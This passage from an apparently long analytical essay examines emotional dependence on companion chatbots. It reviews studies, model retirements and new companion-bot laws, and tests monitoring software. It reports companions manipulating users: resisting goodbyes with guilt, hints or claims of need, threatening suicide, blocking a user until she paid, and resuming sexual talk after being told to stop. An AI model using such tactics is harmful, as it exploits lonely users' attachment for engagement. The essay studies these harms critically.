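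Appearance did matter to some of the others. One man preferred the app Nomi to Replika because Nomi's pictures looked like a normal person. Another had decided to leave the app Kindroid but went back because his companions could wave and move their mouths as they talked. Still pictures might have made it easier for him to stay away.

The best data on voice come from Fang and colleagues, who found no significant difference in emotional dependence between people assigned to text and people assigned to voice. Those participants started with one or the other, so the result doesn't show what happens when users lose a voice they are used to. Removing voice would also exclude people who find typing or reading difficult. Theory and data both indicate that removing voice is a weak safeguard on its own, and that a company which did so would also have to watch the chatbot's wording.

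### Holding back, and letting users choose

A chatbot has no reluctance of its own to slow an affectionate user down, but a designer could build in a substitute.

Chen and Hiniker make a slightly different recommendation, that companions should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it. Their interviews show why, as they include three advances that a chatbot would not have made if it only matched its user. One woman's chatbot finished an essay by thanking its "human partner" and then asked if she was willing, which is how their romance began. Another woman's chatbot took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. A man who had set up a scene with separate bedrooms found that his companion had climbed into his bed.

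Matching the user's warmth doesn't help when the user keeps escalating. Suppose a chatbot starts at 5 on a ten-point scale of warmth, and the user always writes one point more warmly than its last reply. A chatbot that matches the user will reach 10 after five exchanges. A chatbot that moves only halfway from 5 to the user's level will reply at 5.5, then 5.75, and never exceed 6, while the user levels off at 7. The second rule is closer to what happens between two people, because one person's reluctance limits how warm both become.

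Holding back when someone becomes more intense is risky, because people often do so when something has gone wrong. Someone who writes "you're all I have" on the night of a bereavement could take a lukewarm reply as rejection. Like the couples described earlier, users might also try to repair the conversation, so a chatbot that held back could receive more messages at first. It could reduce the risk by limiting its declarations of affection while still responding closely to what the person says. This assumes that closeness cues can be separated from responsiveness in this way, which researchers have not yet tested.

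Letting users set the closeness would suit those who want less of it. A setting that worked would have solved the problem for two of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed, who had told their companions to stop turning conversations sexual. One companion apologised and then did it again, and the other replied that sexuality was part of its nature.

Letting users set the chatbot's warmth would do much less for someone who wants more closeness than is good for them. A comfortable level of intimacy is not necessarily a safe one, and the people most at risk may be the first to turn the warmth up. Kirk and colleagues note that the large providers now offer a choice between friendly and professional tones, and warn that this choice has more serious effects than it appears to. As a compromise, providers could let users lower the warmth instantly but make them wait a day before raising it.

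Equilibrium theory supports having the chatbot hold back its warmth more directly than it supports any other measure. There is less data on this measure than on the others, because the trials so far gave each person a chatbot whose warmth was fixed in advance.

### Goodbyes and claims of need

If giving shorter replies or choosing safer topics doesn't reduce closeness enough, a user can still leave. A chatbot that makes leaving harder interferes with the user's last means of controlling closeness.

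Chen and Hiniker's participants had many stories of this kind. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He asked what was worrying it. A woman whose companion acted jealous of her real boyfriend began calling him "my boy best friend" in their chats. Another woman tried to break up with a character who had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. A fourth participant's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages winning it back, and then she had to pay.

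Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning that they serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these designs are, and some participants may be unusual because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Interviews with users also can't establish that a company intended these patterns, since a model trained on many romance novels may produce jealous replies without being designed to.

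A larger study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), measured how often companions resist a goodbye. A language model played the user in chats with six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected and judged 200 replies from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
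| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, made the user feel they were leaving too soon. "You're leaving already?" is mild, and a human friend might well say it. Other replies claimed that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described physically stopping the user.

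To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up the app. The table shows the averages.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
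|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Replies in which the chatbot said it needed the user were among the least effective, and they put people off the app. Hinting that it had something left to say was by far the most effective, and people did not think worse of the company for it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to stop the pleading but not the hinting, and a rule that covered only claims of need would still allow the most effective tactic.

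De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and that anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Guilt had no detectable effect, and enjoyment did not keep people talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many people were polite, even when the chatbot had written that it grabbed them, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock.

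None of this is evidence of emotional dependence. The extra time averaged less than two minutes, and in a third experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to carry on. The plea of need could have more effect in a real relationship. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt from a single short chat, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are already close to. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who had been with their companions for months, did feel responsible for them.

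The main argument for this measure is that users would lose little, and nothing that the experiments found they enjoyed. Flourish, a wellness app, already does without such replies. Some people do want a jealous character in a story, but a chatbot can play one and still drop the part when the user says goodnight. The companies would lose some engagement.

Developers could also test for the problem easily. De Freitas and colleagues needed only a model to play the user, a list of goodbyes and two people to judge the replies, and a company could repeat this before every release. The tests should also include long simulated relationships, because four exchanges can't show how a companion behaves after a year. Goodbyes are a good moment to test because heavily engaged users say them most often. In the three sets of real conversations the researchers examined, between 12% and 23% of conversations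 contained a goodbye, but more than half of the very long ones did.

### Limiting what the chatbot remembers

Reis and Shaver's account of intimacy gives a reason to limit a chatbot's memory, since remembering is good evidence of having listened. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said that her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days before, which made her feel that he cared. Another grew fonder of her companion as it adapted to her, until it "became more than a tool".

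The trial evidence doesn't support this, since memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' study, at least over a month. Memory did make AI in general seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points out of 100.

If a chatbot's memory were limited, users would have to explain their circumstances again and again, and the chatbot couldn't take into account a mention of suicide from the week before. On present evidence, the risk of dependence is a poor reason to accept these drawbacks. Privacy may be a better reason, because the company stores whatever the chatbot remembers. Participants in the trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their ratings for other signs of attachment.

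### When warmth disappears overnight

These measures are easier to apply to a new chatbot than to one people already love. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to like the cold versions, but they had not used a warm version first.

Equilibrium theory predicts that people will try to restore closeness when it falls below the level they are used to. With a chatbot, they might write more affectionately or bring up more personal subjects. The theory does not cover mourning.

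In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had always responded to sexual advances now answered, "let's change the subject". Users mourned, and moderators of the Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*.

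Negative posts on those forums rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, so part of the increase came from people posting more. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it barely changed over the same weeks of the previous year. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

The same researchers had asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. The 120 who answered rated the loss of their Replika at 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for their favourite brand and 75 for their pet. They came from Replika's own online communities, so they were probably more devoted than most users, but those are the users a sudden change will hurt.

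In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within days it restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% were about losing a tool users relied on for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how the average user felt.

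Many people experienced the change from GPT-4o to its successors as a loss of warmth. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described the successors as "cold" and "robotic", but disputes that a loss of empathy was the real difference.

These reactions fit equilibrium theory only loosely. People tried to get the closeness back, but mostly by appealing to the company. Public posts don't show what people wrote to the chatbots, where compensation would appear. Attachment theory fits at least as well, since it predicts that people will protest when separated from a source of comfort.

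A third explanation is that users felt their companion had been replaced by somebody else, which De Freitas and colleagues call identity discontinuity. One user Lai quotes said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) develops the concept, proposing that people grieve and want the old version back only after they conclude that the original is gone.

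If people miss a certain level of closeness, an equally warm replacement should satisfy them. If they miss a particular character, it won't, and a company might do less harm by keeping the character recognisable while making it somewhat cooler. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving some users a chatbot with a new but equally warm personality, and others the same personality with less warmth. De Freitas and colleagues review earlier research on how people judge identity, which suggests that changes in someone's morals or personality are more disruptive than changes in their memories.

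*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study, examined Reddit posts around 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users less help with the transition.

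Reducing a chatbot's warmth may not always cause this much distress. Do and colleagues included a change only if a platform had closed or cut off access, or if there was already a record of users reacting badly, so their sample leaves out small reductions in affection that nobody complained about. The posts also describe communities rather than individuals, so some of the rise may come from a change in who was posting.

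### Cooling a chatbot gradually

Making a chatbot less warm gradually might avoid some of the shock. As with gradual warming, the discrepancy-arousal model predicts a milder reaction if the user's expectations keep up with the change. But equilibrium theory implies that a user whose comfortable level of closeness hasn't moved will end up just as far below it as after a sudden change.

None of the trials described here compared gradual with sudden cooling, but some evidence suggests that warning people helps. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end. The warning helped strongly attached people most. Users also care about how a model is retired. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a much larger analysis of posts about GPT-4o, found that people discussed notice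 periods, the pace of retirement and whether a replacement was ready.

A company should not secretly make a companion chatbot less warm, even gradually. Users would probably notice eventually, and someone who senses a partner withdrawing but can't find out why may blame themselves. When Replika changed, its users were distressed partly because they did not know why it had changed or how long the change would last.

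Choice seems to affect what people protest about. In Lai's data, 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Keeping the old version available might calm the protest, but it would also leave the most attached people with the chatbot they are attached to. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. A company could combine these by giving new users a less warm companion from the start and offering existing users a gradual, scheduled transition that they can pause.

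### What about people who benefit from warmth?

The most serious objection to these changes is that cooler chatbots will fail people who have little other warmth in their lives. In one of the posts Lai collected, a user writes of GPT-4o, "He brings me comfort and calms me down". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, pays for a companion that claims to have had an unsympathetic family, as he did. He says this invented past helps his mental health, and a rule against made-up experiences would take that help away.

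The trials only partly answer this. Kirk and colleagues detected no lasting benefit from warmth, but their participants were a cross-section of British adults. A small group of isolated people could benefit even if the average effect across such a sample were zero. The evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for an evening is also consistent with this.

A company also can't assume that a less warm chatbot will be as comforting, because warmth is part of what made people in the trial feel understood. Lonely users turn to chatbots to feel cared for, and a cooler chatbot would probably give them less of that feeling.

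The objection has much less force against measures that stop a chatbot from pressuring users to stay. Nobody in the farewell experiments enjoyed the conversation more because the chatbot begged them to stay, and the autistic man's companion could still sympathise with him without threatening to fall apart if he left. A general cap on warmth is harder to justify for someone in his position, because it would take away something he values to prevent a dependence he may not have. The curve also suggests that a mild cap might not prevent dependence.

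## Do notices, time limits, age limits and monitoring reach the cause?

A company can also try to prevent dependence without making its chatbot less warm. It can remind users that they are talking to a machine, limit how long they chat, keep children out, or look for users who are getting into trouble. Lawmakers started with measures of this kind. Because these measures leave the closeness cues in place, they can only help if they interrupt a later step between the cues and harm.

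### What the laws require

Twelve US states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

New York's law has applied since November 2025 and covers users of every age. Its *Notifications* section (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. Another section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), bars companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services.

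California's first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). An adult who signs up for an app that advertises AI girlfriends may therefore never see one. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. For users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and prompt a break at least every three hours.

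Governor Newsom signed a second Californian law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The text published by CalMatters (2026) limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. It also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

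According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the law's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general assistants, which matters because most American companion users rely on general assistants. The paper also reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The law deletes SB 243's rules for minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so California will apparently have neither set of rules for six months, though the crisis protocol will still apply.

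New York's governor signed a second law in October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors. The list, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), includes flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any suggestion that the chatbot is alive or has a personal relationship with the user.

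China's rules, which have applied since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style in continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reports that the rules aim to curb emotional dependency and require platforms to detect distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. Providers must also assess a service's safety before launch and again once it has 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Singer and Sheehan (2026) considered the draft rules a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had first concentrated on controlling online content.

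A narrower EU rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. In October 2025, US senators proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. State legislatures have been far more active. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026.

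The table matches the main duties to the steps of the chain: cues, closeness, attachment, dependence and harm.

| Duty | Where, and status in December 2026 | Step it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid flattery, romance or claims of feeling with minors | New York, from January 2027; California, from July 2027 | Cues |
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | New York and California, in force; EU, due since August 2026 | Closeness |
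| Prompt known minors to take breaks | California, in force until Adam's Law replaces it | Attachment |
| Limit children's time by default | California, from July 2027 | Attachment |
| Limit excessive use | China, in force | Attachment |
| Don't encourage children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | California, from July 2027 | Dependence |
| Detect or respond to suicidal statements | New York and California, in force | Harm |
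| Detect distress and intervene in crises | China, in force | Harm |

The bans in the first row change the chatbot's manner, so New York and California will soon require some of the design changes discussed earlier, but only for minors. Adults in both states get little more than a notice and, in a crisis, a referral.

### Notices that the chatbot is a machine

A notice corrects the belief that the chatbot is human. It can make users feel less close to the chatbot only if that belief contributed to their closeness, and most users of companion chatbots don't hold the belief. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that Replika users remained aware that their companion was artificial, yet most described emotional connections at least as strong as those with people.

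The usual wording, "you are not communicating with a human", also doesn't address other beliefs about the chatbot. Someone can accept that Replika is not human and still believe that it misses them. Many of the same Replika users credited their companions with sentience or personhood. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes people who know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots made AI seem more conscious.

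The experiments by Kleinert and colleagues and by Folk and colleagues, described earlier, gave conflicting results on whether people feel closer to a partner they believe is human. A notice should therefore matter most to users who mistake the chatbot for a human. Neither experiment tested a reminder repeated every few hours, and neither measured dependence.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who backed the state's notice rule, says instead that a reminder interrupts the growth of an emotional attachment. He accepts that users already know the chatbot is AI, but says that "you start to treat it like it is a human". The state seems to share his view, since the governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notices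 under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

If Bores is right, the interruption matters more than the information, and a message such as "You have been chatting for an hour" should work about as well as a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to get one of these messages or none, and comparing their dependence after three months.

A reminder every three hours will rarely interrupt a session. In the MIT Media Lab survey of regular companion users, more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. In New York, someone who chats for fifty minutes four times a day would see the first notice of the day and possibly no other, depending on whether the law treats those sessions as one continuing interaction.

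Reminders could also hurt people. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminders may make isolated users feel more alone, because they remind users that their one source of support is not a person. Transcripts in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) show that this is at least possible. One woman told her chatbot that she felt sad to be venting to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. A man became angry when his Replika asked for his name just after he had revealed his wife's infidelity, and he demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

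Neither of them had received a reminder, so their reactions don't show what effect one would have. The woman's sadness could have been useful if it had led her to call a friend. But the cases are a good reason to time reminders carefully. New York requires a notice "at least every three hours", so a company can show it early, during a lull, instead of in the middle of a conversation about a death. A notice at the start of a session is easier to defend because it prevents outright deception and barely inconveniences users, but there is no good reason to expect it to prevent much dependence.

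### Break reminders and time limits

Time limits restrict the contact through which a user becomes attached. The main argument for them is that heavier users tend to be more dependent, a finding StateScoop cites in its report on a chatbot bill.

That correlation doesn't show that a limit would work, because dependence can also cause heavy use. Suppose a man talks to his chatbot for three hours a night because he already depends on it. A two-hour limit would shorten the conversation by an hour without reducing his dependence. Attachment theory predicts that he will seek the chatbot more urgently when he can't reach it, so a limit that locks him out when he feels worst could make him feel more dependent.

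Zhao and colleagues' trial, in which people gave up AI assistants, is the closest thing to a direct test of time limits. But the researchers measured loneliness, not dependence, and a complete break differs from a daily limit. A better test would randomly assign companion users to different daily limits and then ask how much they need the chatbot.

California's limits are also high compared with the amount of contact that produced attachment in the trials. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to their chatbots for only 100 to 200 minutes in a month, and the warmer versions still made them sadder to stop. A child who uses the full two hours each day will pass 200 minutes on the second day. The limit applies to each company separately, so a child who uses chatbots from two companies can spend four hours a day talking to them.

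A better argument for a two-hour limit is that it leaves time for sleep, homework and friends. A teenager could still be attached to the chatbot, or even dependent on it, but it would interfere less with the rest of their life. The limit would then act on the last step of the chain, and researchers should judge it by how children spend the time they get back, since little changes if they spend it scrolling through videos alone.

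A break reminder is weaker than a limit because users can dismiss it. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* says the Chinese draft includes a prompt after two hours of continuous use and a duty to make leaving easy. Both are needed because suggesting a break achieves little if the chatbot then asks why the user is leaving already. Adam's Law requires operators to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, but its wording may not cover a chatbot that hints it has one more thing to say, which was the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

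### Are children more at risk?

The theories of the 1960s help little in deciding who needs protection. Aiello found that men and women were comfortable at different distances, but preferring closeness is not the same as being vulnerable to dependence. Neither theory covers how age changes the risk.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines young people's accounts relevant to teenagers' overreliance on companions. Users valued a chatbot that was always available and asked for nothing in return, and they could get support without asking permission. Some felt guilty about leaving the chatbot, and its apparent emotions could make a relationship with a real person feel like a betrayal.

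Accounts like these show how dependence can develop in a teenager, but not whether it is more common in teenagers than in adults. Adults describe similar experiences. In Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts, one adult told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. The month-long trials recruited adults, so they can't answer the question either.

Much of the political case for safeguards is based on deaths. Nguyen and colleagues describe the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. His mother alleges that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from other activities. Such cases show how bad the outcome can be, but not how often it happens or whether the closeness cues caused it. Lawmakers can still reasonably require less proof to protect children than to restrict adults, since children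 are less able to judge how a product affects them.

An age limit would not prevent most cases of dependence if most users are adults. Suppose 4% of a hypothetical app's 800 adult users and 8% of its 200 minors become dependent. An age limit would prevent 16 of the 48 cases. It would also exclude 184 minors who would not have become dependent, some of whom may have found the chatbot helpful.

The main objection to strict rules is that they could restrict too much. Newsom rejected an earlier Californian bill, AB 1064, in 2025. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports his concern that its broad restrictions could unintentionally become a total ban for minors. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council similarly objected that New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools.

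The objection partly applies to New York's list. A homework assistant that says "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might be giving a personal opinion, which the law bans for minors. The law also stops a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. Taken literally, that includes a remark about self-harm made the previous evening. The state's separate duty to detect suicidal statements still applies, but the chatbot would have to respond to each one without using that earlier information. California also turns off long-term memory for children by default, but exempts information needed to keep the child safe. California's rule is better, especially because memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

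Age rules require companies to find out who is a child. Eichen and Leong explain that Californian operators can rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes to the app. For web browsers, where they will need another method, the state's proposed regulations allow facial analysis or government identification but do not accept a user's own statement of their age. Operators can avoid checking by giving everyone the children's protections. New York requires companies to offer a choice of methods, at least one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Even so, an adult who wants a romantic companion may have to prove their age to a company that will then store their most private conversations.

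### Screening vulnerable adults

A company could instead ask new adult users about loneliness or mental health and restrict those who seem vulnerable. But the trials described earlier give too little evidence about who is most susceptible for a company to know whom to restrict. Lonely people may be at higher risk, but companions also seem to comfort them, at least for an evening.

Screening at sign-up also happens too early. If attachment theory is right, people become dependent when they are distressed and the chatbot reliably soothes them. Someone who is content when they fill in a questionnaire in January may lose a parent in June, which might show up in their conversations but can't show up in their earlier answers.

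### Monitoring conversations for signs of dependence

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether software can find such signs. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance on a companion and, separately, 35 harms that might result. Human coders then applied both lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers left out histories that consisted only of role-play.

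At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and at least one harm appeared in 10.5%. The 63% figure is not a rate of dependence, because nearly two thirds of the instances involved either sharing details of one's private life or treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One user counted as treating a chatbot as a companion because they asked it about its life as a spy. Like the questionnaires discussed at the start, these behaviours describe companionship more than need.

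The researchers then asked three openly available language models to find each behaviour. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of messages showing it that the software flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best result for seven of the behaviours.

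| Behaviour | Messages | Histories | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Seeking comfort from the chatbot | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting the chatbot judge emotional matters | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress about the bond with the chatbot | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Saying that only the chatbot meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Seeing no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
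| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The software met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70, for 12 of the 14 behaviours. It missed every instance of the two rarest, which are among the most worrying. It did well at detecting distress about the bond, but those messages came from only two people, so the result may not hold for others.

These scores probably overstate how well a live system would work. Nguyen and colleagues tried several models and methods on each behaviour and reported the best result, which favours lucky results. The software could also use up to five later messages when classifying each message, but a live monitor would have to wait for those messages or work without them.

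The biggest problem is that the tests contained one real case for every four other messages, when real cases are much rarer in ordinary conversation. If precision and recall were both 0.78 for messages that seek comfort from the chatbot, then in a test with 100 real cases and 400 other messages, the software would catch 78 real cases and wrongly flag 22 (5.5%) of the other messages. But only 178 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection were real cases. At the same error rates, the software would catch 139 of them and wrongly flag about 690 other messages, so only one flag in six would be correct. Wrong flags might be less common in practice, because the researchers deliberately filled half of the comparison group with messages that showed other risky behaviours.

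A company should therefore not act on a single flag. Patterns are more reliable, as Nguyen and colleagues argue. Suppose two people each send 1,000 messages, and one never seeks comfort from the chatbot while the other does so in a quarter of them. With the error rates above, the software would flag about 55 of the first person's messages and 236 of the second's. The company would need to compare the share of each person's messages that is flagged, because a talkative user with no problem will collect dozens of flags over a year.

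The risk may also lie in patterns. The five histories with the most signs of overreliance contained 61% of all messages showing any. But the link between these signs and harm is still uncertain, because only 12 histories contained a harm, and the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which overlap with the behaviours supposed to predict them. Coders could also see only what users typed, so they would have missed someone who had stopped seeing friends but never mentioned it.

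Monitoring helps only if someone responds to what it detects, and the American laws mostly require a response to suicidal statements, long after dependence could have begun. Under Adam's Law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents.

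If a user shows signs of dependence but isn't in crisis, a company could start with small steps, such as having the chatbot ask who else the user has talked to about the problem. Even sensible advice can go wrong, as when one woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study was told by her chatbot to see a therapist and replied that she was starting to hate herself and couldn't afford one. A useful response would have included a free source of help.
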